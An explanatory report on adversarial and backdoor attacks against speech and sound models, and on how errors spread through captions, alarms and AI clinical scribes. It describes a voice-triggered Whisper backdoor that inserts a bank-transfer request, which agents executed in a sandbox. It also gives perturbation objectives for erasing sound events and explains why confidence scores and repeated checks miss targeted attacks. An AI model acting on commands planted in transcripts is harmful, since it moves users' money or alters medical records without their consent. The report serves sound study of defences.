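A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that a particular trigger activates. Earlier audio backdoors responded to sounds such as birdsong, footsteps or ultrasound, so the attacker had to get the right sound to the device. *You Are the Trigger*, published in October 2026, removes that requirement by using a chosen person's ordinary voice as the trigger. The researchers first trained Whisper to tell speakers apart, then to add a request for a 5,000-dollar bank transfer whenever it transcribed the actress Judi Dench. They needed only two minutes of real recordings of her and 18 minutes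 of cloned speech. The request appeared in 93.2% of transcripts of new recordings of her and 1.7% of transcripts of other people. Agents given transcripts containing the request made the transfer in a sandbox between 47.9% (Claude Haiku) and 82.3% (Claude Opus) of the time. With Opus, the two rates together mean that the attack would succeed on roughly 77% of her recordings. The agent had little chance of spotting the fraud because the request arrived as part of its user's own message. In a simpler test, where Whisper only had to output a fixed phrase, the backdoor worked on 90% of Dench's recordings, but backdoors for four other actors' voices worked on only 50% to 68% of theirs. Further training on clean recordings almost eliminated the fixed-phrase backdoor in Whisper. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the backdoor still worked about a third of the time after further training on recordings of European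 Parliament speeches.

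## How exposed are assistive technology and monitoring systems?

Assistive and monitoring systems mostly report what is happening around a microphone. A successful attack may stop a caption or an alarm from appearing and leave no trace, whereas an agent that follows a hidden command leaves traces such as a bank transfer or a sent message. Most of the evidence about assistive and monitoring systems comes from attacks on similar models, so the table separates what researchers have tested from what those attacks only suggest.

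| Use | Who could place sound there | Evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Live captions | People in the room or on the call, publishers of a video | Inferred from attacks on speech recognisers |
| Sound alerts for deaf people | Anyone within earshot | Inferred from attacks on sound-event detectors |
| Scene description for blind people | Bystanders, if the assistant takes in live sound | Inferred from attacks on trimodal models |
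| Voice control for people with motor impairments | Bystanders, media playing nearby | Inferred from attacks on phone assistants |
| Glass-break detection at home | A burglar | Tested on a product with ordinary noise, in a small trial |
| Detection of sound events in security and industry | An intruder, an insider | Demonstrated on models of this kind, using files |
| Video moderation | The uploader | Demonstrated with misleading text, inferred for altered sound |
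| Call monitoring | Either party to the call | Inferred from attacks on speech recognisers |
| Clinical scribes | Patients, companions, anyone on a video consultation | Inferred from attacks on speech recognisers |

### Captions and sound alerts for deaf people

Captioning software transcribes whatever speech reaches the microphone, and sound-alert apps monitor for sounds such as a doorbell or a smoke alarm. Deaf people use these tools in place of hearing, so they can't check the output by listening, as a hearing person could. If an alert fails to appear, the screen looks the same as when the house is quiet.

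This also spares the attacker the hardest part, which is hiding the audio from listeners. Much of the research on adversarial audio concerns that problem, but if the only person nearby is deaf, a loud hiss may work as well as a carefully masked sound. However, deaf and hard-of-hearing people differ greatly in how much sound they receive, as *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), on how people with different hearing abilities recognise deepfakes, points out.

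Captions also remove clues that something is wrong with the sound. The same paper cites research in which people who had only a transcript detected deepfakes at close to chance level, and did better when they also had the audio. A caption would also leave out a burst of static or an odd echo.

Liao and colleagues played altered speech through a loudspeaker, and it confused a recogniser but stayed clear to listeners. If a lecture included such a recording, hearing people in the audience could follow it without realising that the captions were useless. The test did not include a captioning product, so this exposure is inferred.

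A deaf reader would probably notice captions that bad. They would also notice if a speaker's lips moved and no text appeared, which the clip that silences Whisper might cause. Lip-reading and context are much less helpful for catching a plausible sentence that gives the wrong time or omits the word "not".

Sound alerts are harder to check because the sound may have no visible source. In a survey reported in *UbiHearo* (2026), 65% to 71% of deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they missed sound events more than once a day, depending on whether they were at home, at school or work, on the move or outdoors. The causes they gave included short sounds, background noise and overlapping sources. When outdoors and moving, 63% gave top priority to a fast response. A faster alert usually has to rely on less audio, which makes it harder to distinguish a car horn from the surrounding traffic.

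In *Not There Yet*, Huang, Chhabria and Jain (2023) had ten deaf and hard-of-hearing people use SoundWatch, a sound-recognition app for smartwatches, for three weeks. The app made them more aware of their surroundings and helped with everyday tasks. But background noise, the variety of real sounds and confusion between similar ones made it too unreliable for daily life. These failures happened without an attacker, and they would make an attack hard to recognise because the app already misses sounds such as doorbells.

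*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that deaf people checked false alerts with hearing people they trusted. This works when a watch falsely reports a baby crying, but when it misses a real sound, the wearer has no reason to ask.

### Scene description for blind people

By 2025, blind people were using multimodal models through apps such as Be My AI, Microsoft's Seeing AI and Envision, and through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. An app takes in no sound while describing a photograph. An attacker's sound could garble a spoken question, but it couldn't change how the model interprets the picture.

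Live assistants are more exposed because they take in sound and video together. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT's voice and video mode indoors and outdoors. The participants' phones had a clip-on guide for finding the mute button because ChatGPT would otherwise have overheard them talking to the researchers, and it would have picked up a stranger's voice just as easily.

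ChatGPT was useful when the scene was static. One participant held up three chocolate bars, and it correctly told him which had the most cocoa. It was less reliable about distances and positions, and because it tended to agree with users, it confirmed some things that were wrong. It also asked participants to check things visually or find a sighted person, and it never fully adapted after they explained that they could not see. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but blind users still can't check the answers by sight.

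The evidence that such an assistant could be attacked comes from Hussain and colleagues, who spoiled many of VideoLLAMA2's descriptions of home videos by adding sound. But they added the sound to files, it was louder than the original soundtrack, and two other models resisted similar attacks much better.

A blind person would hear a sound that loud, probably sooner than most people. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), 14 of 15 blind and low-vision participants said they needed their ears free to follow their surroundings. So an attacker can't rely on the sound going unheard, as they could with a deaf user. But someone who hears a strange noise in the street has little reason to suspect that it could change a description of the camera image.

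A blind user also can't tell from an assistant's silence alone whether an object is absent or the model has failed. One participant in the same study had asked an assistant to say when it recognised a door, then pointed the phone at the door for a long time and got no reaction. *AIDEN* (2025), a 28-participant pilot study of an assistant, warns that a plausible but wrong description may do more harm than no description.

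Alharbi's team interviewed 26 blind people about how they check assistive tools. The interviewees tested the tools on familiar things when little was at stake, used their other senses, switched between apps and devices, and asked sighted people when it seemed worth it. These checks take time and miss some errors, since two different cans, for example, can feel the same. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites earlier work in which blind participants used an object recogniser to identify food packages and noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts.

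Some of this checking can be automated. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a prototype that asks three models to describe an image three times each and reports where the nine descriptions disagree. With it, 15 blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. Even a small mistake can matter, such as reading "6mg" as "8mg" on a medicine label.

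The study dealt with images and ordinary errors, not attacks. Asking one model the same question repeatedly would probably not expose an attack that makes it give the same wrong answer every time. Asking different models is more promising because attacks often fail to transfer between them, but nine descriptions would be of little use to someone about to cross a road.

### Voice control for people with motor impairments

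People who can't easily use their hands can operate a phone or computer by speaking. The software listens for commands and dictated text, and anyone nearby can add speech or noise to what it picks up.

The ultrasonic attacks on Siri and other assistants show that hidden commands can get through the microphones that users of assistive technology rely on. We can only infer whether they would work against a particular voice-control feature, since features differ in which commands they accept and how they recognise their user. Noise that only blocks recognition may be the more serious threat. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, whispered commands rarely took control of an agent but often kept it from completing the user's own request.

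When noise blocks or changes a voice command, most people are only inconvenienced, because they can pick up the phone and type. Someone with no other means of input could be unable to call for help or unlock a door. Unlike a deaf or blind user, this person can often both hear the sound and see that the wrong thing has happened. But "stop" and "undo" are also spoken commands, and the same noise can block them.

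### Missed events and false alarms

A monitoring system processes sound continuously, with no one waiting for a response, and notifies a person only when it detects something. It can miss an event or report one that did not happen, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

*A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026) gives an idea of how often a gunshot detector makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. The system missed 25 of 138 gunshots (18%) and raised false alarms for 17 of 140 other sounds (12%).

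A 12% false-alarm rate is worse than it looks because gunshots are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the sounds are gunshots, the system detects a share $d$ of them, and it raises a false alarm for a share $a$ of everything else, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}.$$

Suppose there is one gunshot for every 1,000 other sounds of the kind in the test. The system would raise about 121 false alarms for every 0.82 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 150 would be genuine. An operator would soon want a stricter setting, which would miss more gunshots. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for a few weeks until the staff stop responding or turn the sensitivity down. The gunshot study didn't test this last step, which is an inference about how people would behave.

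People can investigate a false alarm because it comes with a time and place, but they won't know to investigate a missed event unless they find other evidence, such as a broken window. Listening to all the audio is impractical because a hundred microphones record 2,400 hours of sound a day, and 300 people would have to work eight-hour shifts to hear it all once.

### Erasing one sound and inserting another

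Researchers have attacked sound classifiers since at least 2019. *SirenAttack* (2019) targeted them along with systems that recognise speech, speakers and musical genres. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) compared four attack methods on five models trained on the same data. The thesis *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection* tested black-box attacks on such models.

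A classifier gives a label to a clip. A detector also has to say when each sound starts and stops, including sounds that overlap. Its output is a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each moment and a column for each type of sound. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, tried to change a few cells of this grid and leave the rest alone, for example to replace an opening door with a barking dog. As white-box attackers, they solved

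$$\min_{\delta}\ L_{\text{adv}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{pre}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tau .$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ covers only the targeted cells and falls as their values approach those in $y^*$, which are 0 to delete a sound and 1 to insert one. $L_{\text{pre}}$ covers all the other cells and rises when their values change. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The perturbation lasts only as long as the targeted event, which was three seconds in the main test.

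The team ran the attack on an older detector, CRNN, and a newer one, ATST-SED. On CRNN, it changed 82% of the targeted cells and mistakenly changed 5.2% of the others. On ATST-SED, those figures were 92% and 0.7%. With three two-second edits in the same clip, the success rates were slightly higher, at 83% on CRNN and 97% on ATST-SED.

The abstract instead highlights "editing precision" of 94.56% and 99.11%, a figure that says little about whether the attack works. It is the share of all the cells in the grid that end up as the attacker wants. If a share $p$ of the cells are targets, it equals

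$$p\times\text{attack success rate}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{share of other cells changed}).$$

The published results imply that $p$ was only about 2% for CRNN and 3% for ATST-SED. An attack that did nothing would therefore score about 98% on CRNN, which is better than the real attack's score, and about 97% on ATST-SED.

Even the 82% and 92% figures are percentages of moments of sound, not of alarms suppressed. If a security system needs only a fraction of a second of breaking glass to raise an alarm, the remaining 8% of a three-second event could still trigger it. The main results also combine insertions with deletions, so they don't show how often the attack could hide a break-in.

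The perturbation is probably louder than its signal-to-noise ratio suggests, because the ratio is averaged over the whole clip. For ATST-SED, that average was 13.55 decibels. If a perturbation lasts three seconds in a 10-second clip and the original is equally loud throughout, the ratio during those three seconds is only about 8 decibels, which means the added sound has roughly a seventh of the original's power.

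Su and colleagues computed each perturbation for an existing recording and added it to the file. The attack as tested therefore suits someone who can alter a recording or an audio feed before the detector receives it, such as an insider. The burglar they imagine, who hides the sound of a forced door, doesn't know the exact waveform the door will produce and can't add a matching sound to it through the air. To work at the door, the attack would need a sound that hides many different noises and still works when played in a room.

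The same distinction applies in factories, where software listens for faults in machines. A missed fault could let a machine wear out, and a false alarm could stop production unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues call verifying the source of non-speech sounds a priority for such systems, and list security beyond speech among the field's unresolved problems.

### A glass-break alert in a noisy room

*Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (2021), a paper on audio event detection, tried a much cruder attack on a real product. It tested whether Google Nest devices detected breaking glass when other noise was present.

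| Condition | Breakages detected |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 6 of 18 |
| Background noise | 2 of 18 |
| White noise | 1 of 12 |
| Recordings of breakages | 0 of 15 |

A deaf person who lives alone might have such a device send alerts to a vibrating watch. If these rates held in their home, the device would detect three of every nine broken windows in quiet, but only one with background noise. The noise would therefore suppress two alerts, and the device would have missed the other six windows even in quiet. In all eight cases, the watch would stay still, and the resident could not tell an attack from an ordinary miss or an uneventful night.

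The crash could wake a hearing person, who might also wonder about the noise before it. The deaf resident would probably learn of the break-in by seeing the window or the burglar, or by feeling a draught. The noise in the test was audible, so a neighbour might hear it, but it would not sound like an attack on a computer.

The test had too few trials to settle how much the noise mattered. Even with both kinds of noise combined (3 detections in 30), a difference from the quiet condition at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The device also missed two thirds of the breakages in quiet, which was a bigger problem than the noise. The test is five years old, and current devices may do better.

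None of the 15 recordings of breaking glass triggered the device, so playing one may not be an easy way to cause a false alarm. However, the device also missed most real breakages, so it may just seldom respond to anything.

### Moderating videos

On a video platform, the attacker supplies the file, so they can choose every sample of the soundtrack, subject to the platform's compression, and upload several versions to find out which ones stay online. A moderation model's mistakes either expose viewers to hateful speech or silence the creators of harmless videos. A creator will notice a wrongful removal and may appeal. The platform depends on viewers to report harmful videos that the model misses, but viewers who sought out those videos may not report them.

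The best-known weakness here involves misleading text rather than altered sound. Mustakim and colleagues tested models on 1,009 YouTube Shorts, which four people had labelled as appropriate or inappropriate, and left the soundtracks and pictures unchanged. The models received still frames, a transcript and a description of the audio, followed by text that presented abuse as light-hearted or harmless content as disturbing.

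The models then chose the wrong label for 77% to 95% of the videos. Qwen2.5-VL 7B erred more often on harmless videos, flagging 99% of them and passing 59% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini erred more often on harmful videos, passing 97% of them and flagging 81% of the harmless ones. The five models whose confidence the study rated still gave almost fully confident explanations, so a platform that sent only hesitant decisions to human moderators would have caught few of their mistakes.

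The results are less alarming for a real platform for two reasons. The success rate counts every wrong label, including those the model would have chosen without an attack. The attacker also controlled much of the prompt, including the instructions on how to reason, whereas an uploader normally controls only the video and the text posted with it.

Exposure to altered sound is therefore inferred from the attacks on Whisper and on trimodal models. If an attack silenced the recogniser, the platform could at least flag a video that has audible speech but an empty transcript. A fluent but wrong transcript would be harder to notice.

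### Monitored calls and clinical notes

Call-monitoring software transcribes conversations between companies and their customers, then searches the transcripts for fraud, threats or broken rules. Either party can play sound into the call to disrupt this. A salesperson might do this to hide a false promise, or a fraudster to avoid triggering a warning. The other party would hear an audible attack but might mistake it for a bad line. Supervisors usually review only a sample of calls, and if the software chooses the sample, a call it wrongly classifies as harmless is less likely to be reviewed.

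Attacks on speech recognisers suggest that adversarial audio could also work against call monitoring. However, compression on the phone line could defeat an attack that works on a clean file, so the results for Whisper can't be read as success rates for call monitoring.

An AI clinical scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the medical note. The microphone picks up the doctor, the patient, any relatives and sounds from the corridor. A patient who wants a particular prescription has a motive to influence the note, and a relative in a dispute over the patient's care might have one too. Ordinary noise is a more likely cause of errors than deliberate interference.

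If a medical transcript loses "no" from "no chest pain", or records the wrong dose, the next doctor may act on the error. The language model can make such a mistake harder to notice by turning a garbled transcript into a tidy paragraph. If it also treats overheard speech as instructions, a remark in the room could change the note. Both risks are inferences from how recognisers and language models behave under attack.

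With a scribe, unlike a gunshot detector, someone who was present can check the output. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the consultation may remember that the patient denied having chest pain, but is less likely to remember by the end of a day with 25 patients. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the note contains nothing to disagree with. The patient can also correct the note, but only if someone shows it to them.

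## How do unnoticed errors spread between models and people?

A silent error is a wrong output that gives neither the user nor the system any sign that something is wrong. The user either has not noticed the sound that caused it or has not connected that sound with the output. The output reads like a normal one, and the system doesn't signal uncertainty, for instance with a warning or a low confidence score.

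Whether a wrong output reads normally can be a matter of luck. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes two mistakes, neither caused by an attack, in notes that an AI scribe drafted at a cardiology clinic. In one, the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", which no doctor would overlook. In the other, the scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer. The cardiologists caught both mistakes, but the second reads like an ordinary sentence in a medical note.

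If models became less confident under attack, software could warn users even when the output looked fine. Evidence is mixed on whether attacks lower confidence.

### Does a model become less confident under attack?

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes. Hussain and colleagues combined the probabilities of an answer's $n$ tokens into one score,

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(t_k)\Big),$$

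which is 1 if the model was certain of every token. Perplexity, the measure that Sadasivan et al. used, is 1 divided by this score, so the two can go on the same scale. The infrasound study by Zhang and colleagues gives the probability of the model's final answer.

| Study and task | Clean audio | Attacked audio |
|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues, multiple-choice questions about videos | 0.930 | 0.850 |
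| Zhang and colleagues, emotion in a voice | 0.824 | 0.777 |
| Zhang and colleagues, questions about speech, sounds and music | 0.805 | 0.636 |
| Sadasivan et al., transcripts (converted from average perplexity) | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The first row covers only the questions on which the combined attack succeeded. Other attacks in the same preprint lowered confidence more. The one that draws attention to the sound lowered it from 0.935 to 0.712. But when VideoLLAMA2 described home videos, its confidence stayed at about 0.65, and no attack changed it by more than 0.01. The results for the music questions are unusable because the column headings imply that confidence rose under attack, while the reported differences imply that it fell.

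Zhang and colleagues say that their attack lowers confidence. On the emotion task, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.824 to 0.017, but the model chose a different answer, with a probability that was still 0.777. Software that decides whether to warn a user can use only the second probability, because it has no access to the correct answer.

The transcripts look like the exception. Average perplexity was 1.16 for clean speech, 1.35 with random noise and 10.26 with the attack noise. A few extreme cases account for much of the attack-noise average, which has a standard deviation of 34 and includes one garbled transcript at 613. The typical attacked transcript was therefore less uncertain than the 0.10 in the table suggests.

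Sadasivan's team counted an attack as successful only if the perplexity exceeded that of 99% of clean clips. A wrong but confident transcript counted as a failed attack, so the study's success rate leaves out the silent errors that a user would be least likely to notice.

A confidence warning using the same threshold would flag 1% of clean clips and 62.75% of attacked ones. With the limit on the attack noise's amplitude ten times lower, it would flag only 15.45% of attacked clips, though some of the unflagged clips may have had correct transcripts. It would also flag 17.15% of clips with the louder random noise. Some of these warnings would be justified, because random noise causes mistakes too, but someone who often works in noisy places might learn to ignore them.

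The studies used different models, attacks and tasks, and none compared all the attacks on one model. The form of the answer probably matters, because a multiple-choice answer is short and has few alternatives, whereas a garbled sentence contains many unlikely words. VideoLLAMA2's attacked multiple-choice answers averaged 0.85 and its ordinary descriptions 0.65, so a single threshold that caught the attacked answers would also flag most of the descriptions.

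Confidence is an especially poor warning against a targeted attack. With the attacker's usual loss $L$, the negative log-probability of the wanted answer, the model's confidence in that answer is

$$\text{confidence} = e^{-L/n},$$

and every step that lowers the loss raises the confidence. If the attacker gets the loss for a ten-token reply down to 0.5, the score is $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$, higher than VideoLLAMA2's average on clean videos. Sadasivan's team even used the perplexity of the target phrase as the loss in its targeted attack. So a confidence warning may catch some crude interference, but a successful targeted attack tends to make the model sure of the attacker's words.

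### When a voice in the recording is wrong

An attacker may not need a computed perturbation to make a model report something that isn't there. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took clips of everyday sounds and music and had Gemini 3 Pro invent sounds that were absent from each clip. Some were plausible, such as a dog barking in an outdoor scene, and others were out of place.

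In one test, a typed question asked the model whether the clip contained a sound that was in fact absent. In another, a synthetic voice before the clip made a remark such as "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance", and the model was asked to describe everything it heard. A second language model judged whether each answer treated the absent sound as present. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.4% of 200 examples.

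With out-of-place sounds, the open model Audio Flamingo 3 accepted the absent sound in 1.90% of the typed tests. With the spoken remark, the rate was 53.40% in the paper's text and 58.50% in its results table. The increase is large either way, but the remark may not explain all of it, because the question changed too. A yes-or-no question prompts the model to check for one sound, unlike a request for a full description. The paper reports no test in which models described the same clips without the remark.

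Among the other models, the rate for the same comparison rose from 24% to 74% on GPT-4 Audio and from 11% to 26% on Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 72% to 11% on R1-AQA. The paper's general claim that spoken attacks work much better than typed ones is therefore too strong.

The wording of the user's question had a more consistent effect in the typed tests with out-of-place sounds. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 10.88% of the absent sounds when asked directly whether they were there, and 59.67% when the question took them for granted, for example by asking how far away they were. The rate rose for all six models in the study. A user who already believes a false remark may ask this kind of question, and the model's answer then seems to confirm the belief.

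Seth and colleagues show how such an error can grow during a conversation. A voice at the start of a clip wonders aloud about a car horn, but the rest of the clip is only music. Gemini 3 Pro described a loud, rhythmic wailing over the band and called it the "horn" sound. When asked when the car horn could be heard, it answered 0:08 to 0:12. The exact times make the false report look more reliable.

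Anyone who plays the clip can hear the voice, so the error goes unnoticed only by someone who doesn't listen or doesn't suspect the remark. Qwen2.5-Omni's confidence would not have helped much in catching errors about plausible sounds. The paper reports confident false "yes" answers for 76.3% of plausible sounds and 23.7% of out-of-place ones. These figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably shares of all the confident false answers rather than error rates. They still suggest that the model gives confident false answers most often when the invented sound fits the scene.

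### Invented text in ordinary records

Speech recognisers have invented text without any attacker or misleading remark. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that Whisper did this more often when speakers left longer pauses, which are common in people with aphasia, a language disorder. In one of their examples, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added several invented sentences, including one that said he had killed a number of people.

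Nearly 40% of the passages Whisper invented were harmful or concerning, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). The problem may have been specific to Whisper at that time, because Koenecke's team found none in smaller tests of competing services, according to The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it*.

Medical scribes can add further errors when they turn the conversation into a note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI reviewers confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The failures included missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines, and two products reported physical examinations that were impossible because the consultations were by telephone. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't,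 but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 32 of 33.

The rate depends on what counts as a failure. The AI reviewers were told to reject any complaint they could reasonably dispute. When Fox and colleagues tried different standards on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. This makes it risky to compare their result with others, such as a study cited by *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* in which 70% of draft notes had an error. Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found unsupported statements in 31%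 of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations.

These errors all occurred without an attack, but they would make one harder to detect. If a quarter of notes already contain an error, a deliberate one won't stand out, and a doctor who finds it will probably blame the software.

### How often do people catch the mistakes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Altered sound could cause the first by putting a false sentence in a transcript, and the second by keeping an alarm from going off.

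Few experiments have used spoken output. One of them, *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), gave 81 people short descriptions of symptoms with three possible diagnoses for each. Participants chose one, heard a recommendation in a synthetic voice, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the voice contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. Whether the voice was humanlike, with breaths and hesitations, or flat and mechanical made no detectable difference.

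These results measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often they caught errors. The voice contradicted participants whether or not they were right, and the researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness. Nearly half of the contradictions changed a participant's mind, even though participants knew only what the system had told them about its accuracy. Agreement from the voice made people more confident in their first choice.

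In a 2025 experiment by Biro and others, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted factual errors or harmful omissions. They missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the participants did not adequately address the errors, and that physicians sent some faulty drafts unedited.

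Training in AI doesn't reliably stop people from accepting a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% chose to. NEJM Clinician reports that participants whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors did significantly worse.

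Other studies found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. They had to commit to an answer before receiving the advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance. The design also couldn't test for errors of omission.

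Motivation and effort may explain part of the range. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its errors when doing so took extra effort, and checking a transcript against an hour of audio takes far more effort than approving it.

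Careful human review can remove many errors from notes made from speech. *For the record*, a review of medical speech technology, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But busy clinicians may not review AI notes this well. According to *From authoring to editing*, published studies of AI scribes measure the time doctors save and how burdened they feel, but not whether they catch the errors.

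Doctors' own reports can't show how many errors go unnoticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. 41% corrected nearly all their documents, and 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Both studies count only the errors that a doctor noticed.

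The evidence conflicts on how hard it is to notice missing information. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in another planted-error study, by Biro and others, caught omissions about as often as other errors. It also shows that AI reviewers have a much clearer weakness in catching omissions.

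### One error, from sound to signature

Suppose a doctor on a video call says, "We won't restart the warfarin." Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. A perturbation in the audio, too faint for either person on the call to notice, makes the AI scribe write "We'll restart the warfarin." No published attack has done this to a medical scribe, but the example shows how each step can remove evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

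The patient and the doctor understood each other, so neither has reason to be suspicious. The transcribed sentence is fluent and shows no trace of the perturbation. Even if the software stored a confidence score for each word, the next program may not receive the scores.

A language model then turns the conversation into a note with the line "Plan: restart warfarin." The note omits the doctor's tone, the surrounding discussion and any hesitation. Fox and colleagues found a real failure of this type that involved no attacker. Two of their scribes recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

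The line then enters the patient's record or an assistant's memory, and later notes may copy it. Medical notes already contain repetition. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used to test AI reviewers, 32% of the facts they traced appeared in more than one place. A reader who finds the warfarin plan twice may take the second mention as confirmation of the first. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which people gained confidence from opinions that agreed only because they were redundant.

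An agent might now use the record to draft a prescription. The request names a real drug in a normal dose, so the prescribing software accepts it. The doctor asked to approve the draft sees that it matches the note, and that the note matches the transcript. The doctor who made the call may remember what they said, but a colleague covering for them has only the documents to consult, and those all support the prescription.

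Once someone has signed the record, the error looks better supported. The next model to read it receives the error as a human decision rather than an uncertain transcript. A person can also pass the error back to a model by asking how the patient is responding to warfarin. That question presupposes the mistake, as the questions about absent sounds presupposed that the sounds were there.

### Why more checks may not help

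If a share $a$ of outputs is corrupted and each of $n$ independent checks catches a share $c$ of the errors that reach it, the share of outputs that remain corrupted is

$$a(1-c)^n .$$

Suppose 5% of 10,000 notes (500) are corrupted, and the notes pass through three checks that each catch 60% of the errors that reach them. Then $500 \times 0.4^3 = 32$ errors survive. If reviewers instead caught a third of the errors at each check, as the physicians did with the drafted replies, 148 would survive.

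The formula assumes that an error missed by one check is no harder for the next check to catch than any other. This fails if all the reviewers read the same transcript, because some errors leave no trace in it. Let $h$ be the share of corrupted outputs with no such trace. No reader of the transcript can catch these, however careful. If each check catches a share $c'$ of the rest, what survives is

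$$a\big[h + (1-h)(1-c')^n\big],$$

which never falls below $ah$.

Suppose $h$ is 30%. To catch 60% of all errors, as before, a single check must catch $0.6/0.7 \approx 86\%$ of the detectable ones. The first check then performs exactly as well as in the independent case, but 151 errors survive three checks instead of 32. After ten checks, 150 errors would still remain, whereas independent checks would have left almost none. An organisation that measured only the first check could not tell the two cases apart.

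The same holds when the reviewer is another AI model. Companies often use one to compare a scribe's note with the transcript, but if the transcript is wrong, a note that matches it still passes. These reviewers also miss many errors when the transcript is correct. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and tested whether AI reviewers scored the faulty note lower. Across eight designs, reviewers did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Combining the votes of several reviewers did not make omissions usefully detectable, as one would expect if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

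An attacker can increase the share $h$ by discarding any sound that produces nonsense and keeping one that produces a plausible sentence. Ordinary errors include nonsense such as "plant care", which raises the average catch rate. Catch rates measured on ordinary errors therefore probably overstate how often deliberate ones are caught.

A further check is more useful when it draws on evidence that the earlier ones lacked. In the example where 151 errors went unnoticed, a fourth reading of the transcript would catch about one more. If someone instead replayed the recordings and caught 60% of the remaining errors, about 60 would be left. A person may hear "won't" where the recogniser wrote "we'll", because an attack designed to escape human notice has to leave the words intelligible.

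## Which defences work, and against which attackers?

Replaying a recording can catch an error after it has reached the transcript. Some other defences act earlier, either on the sound or inside the model, while others limit what a misled model can do.

How well a defence works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the sound to get past it, while a non-adaptive attacker designs the sound for an undefended model. Most tests of defences on audio-language models have used only non-adaptive attackers.

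### Cleaning the signal

A perturbation relies on thousands of tiny changes adding up, so a mild distortion can break it while leaving speech clear. Sadasivan et al. tried three such distortions on the noise that made Qwen2-Audio write "Hey Qwen", which were changing the sampling rate, running ordinary noise-reduction software, and passing the sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio. The table shows how often the model still wrote the phrase in ten replies.

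| Treatment | Attack as a file | Attack recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40% or more | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength or less | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
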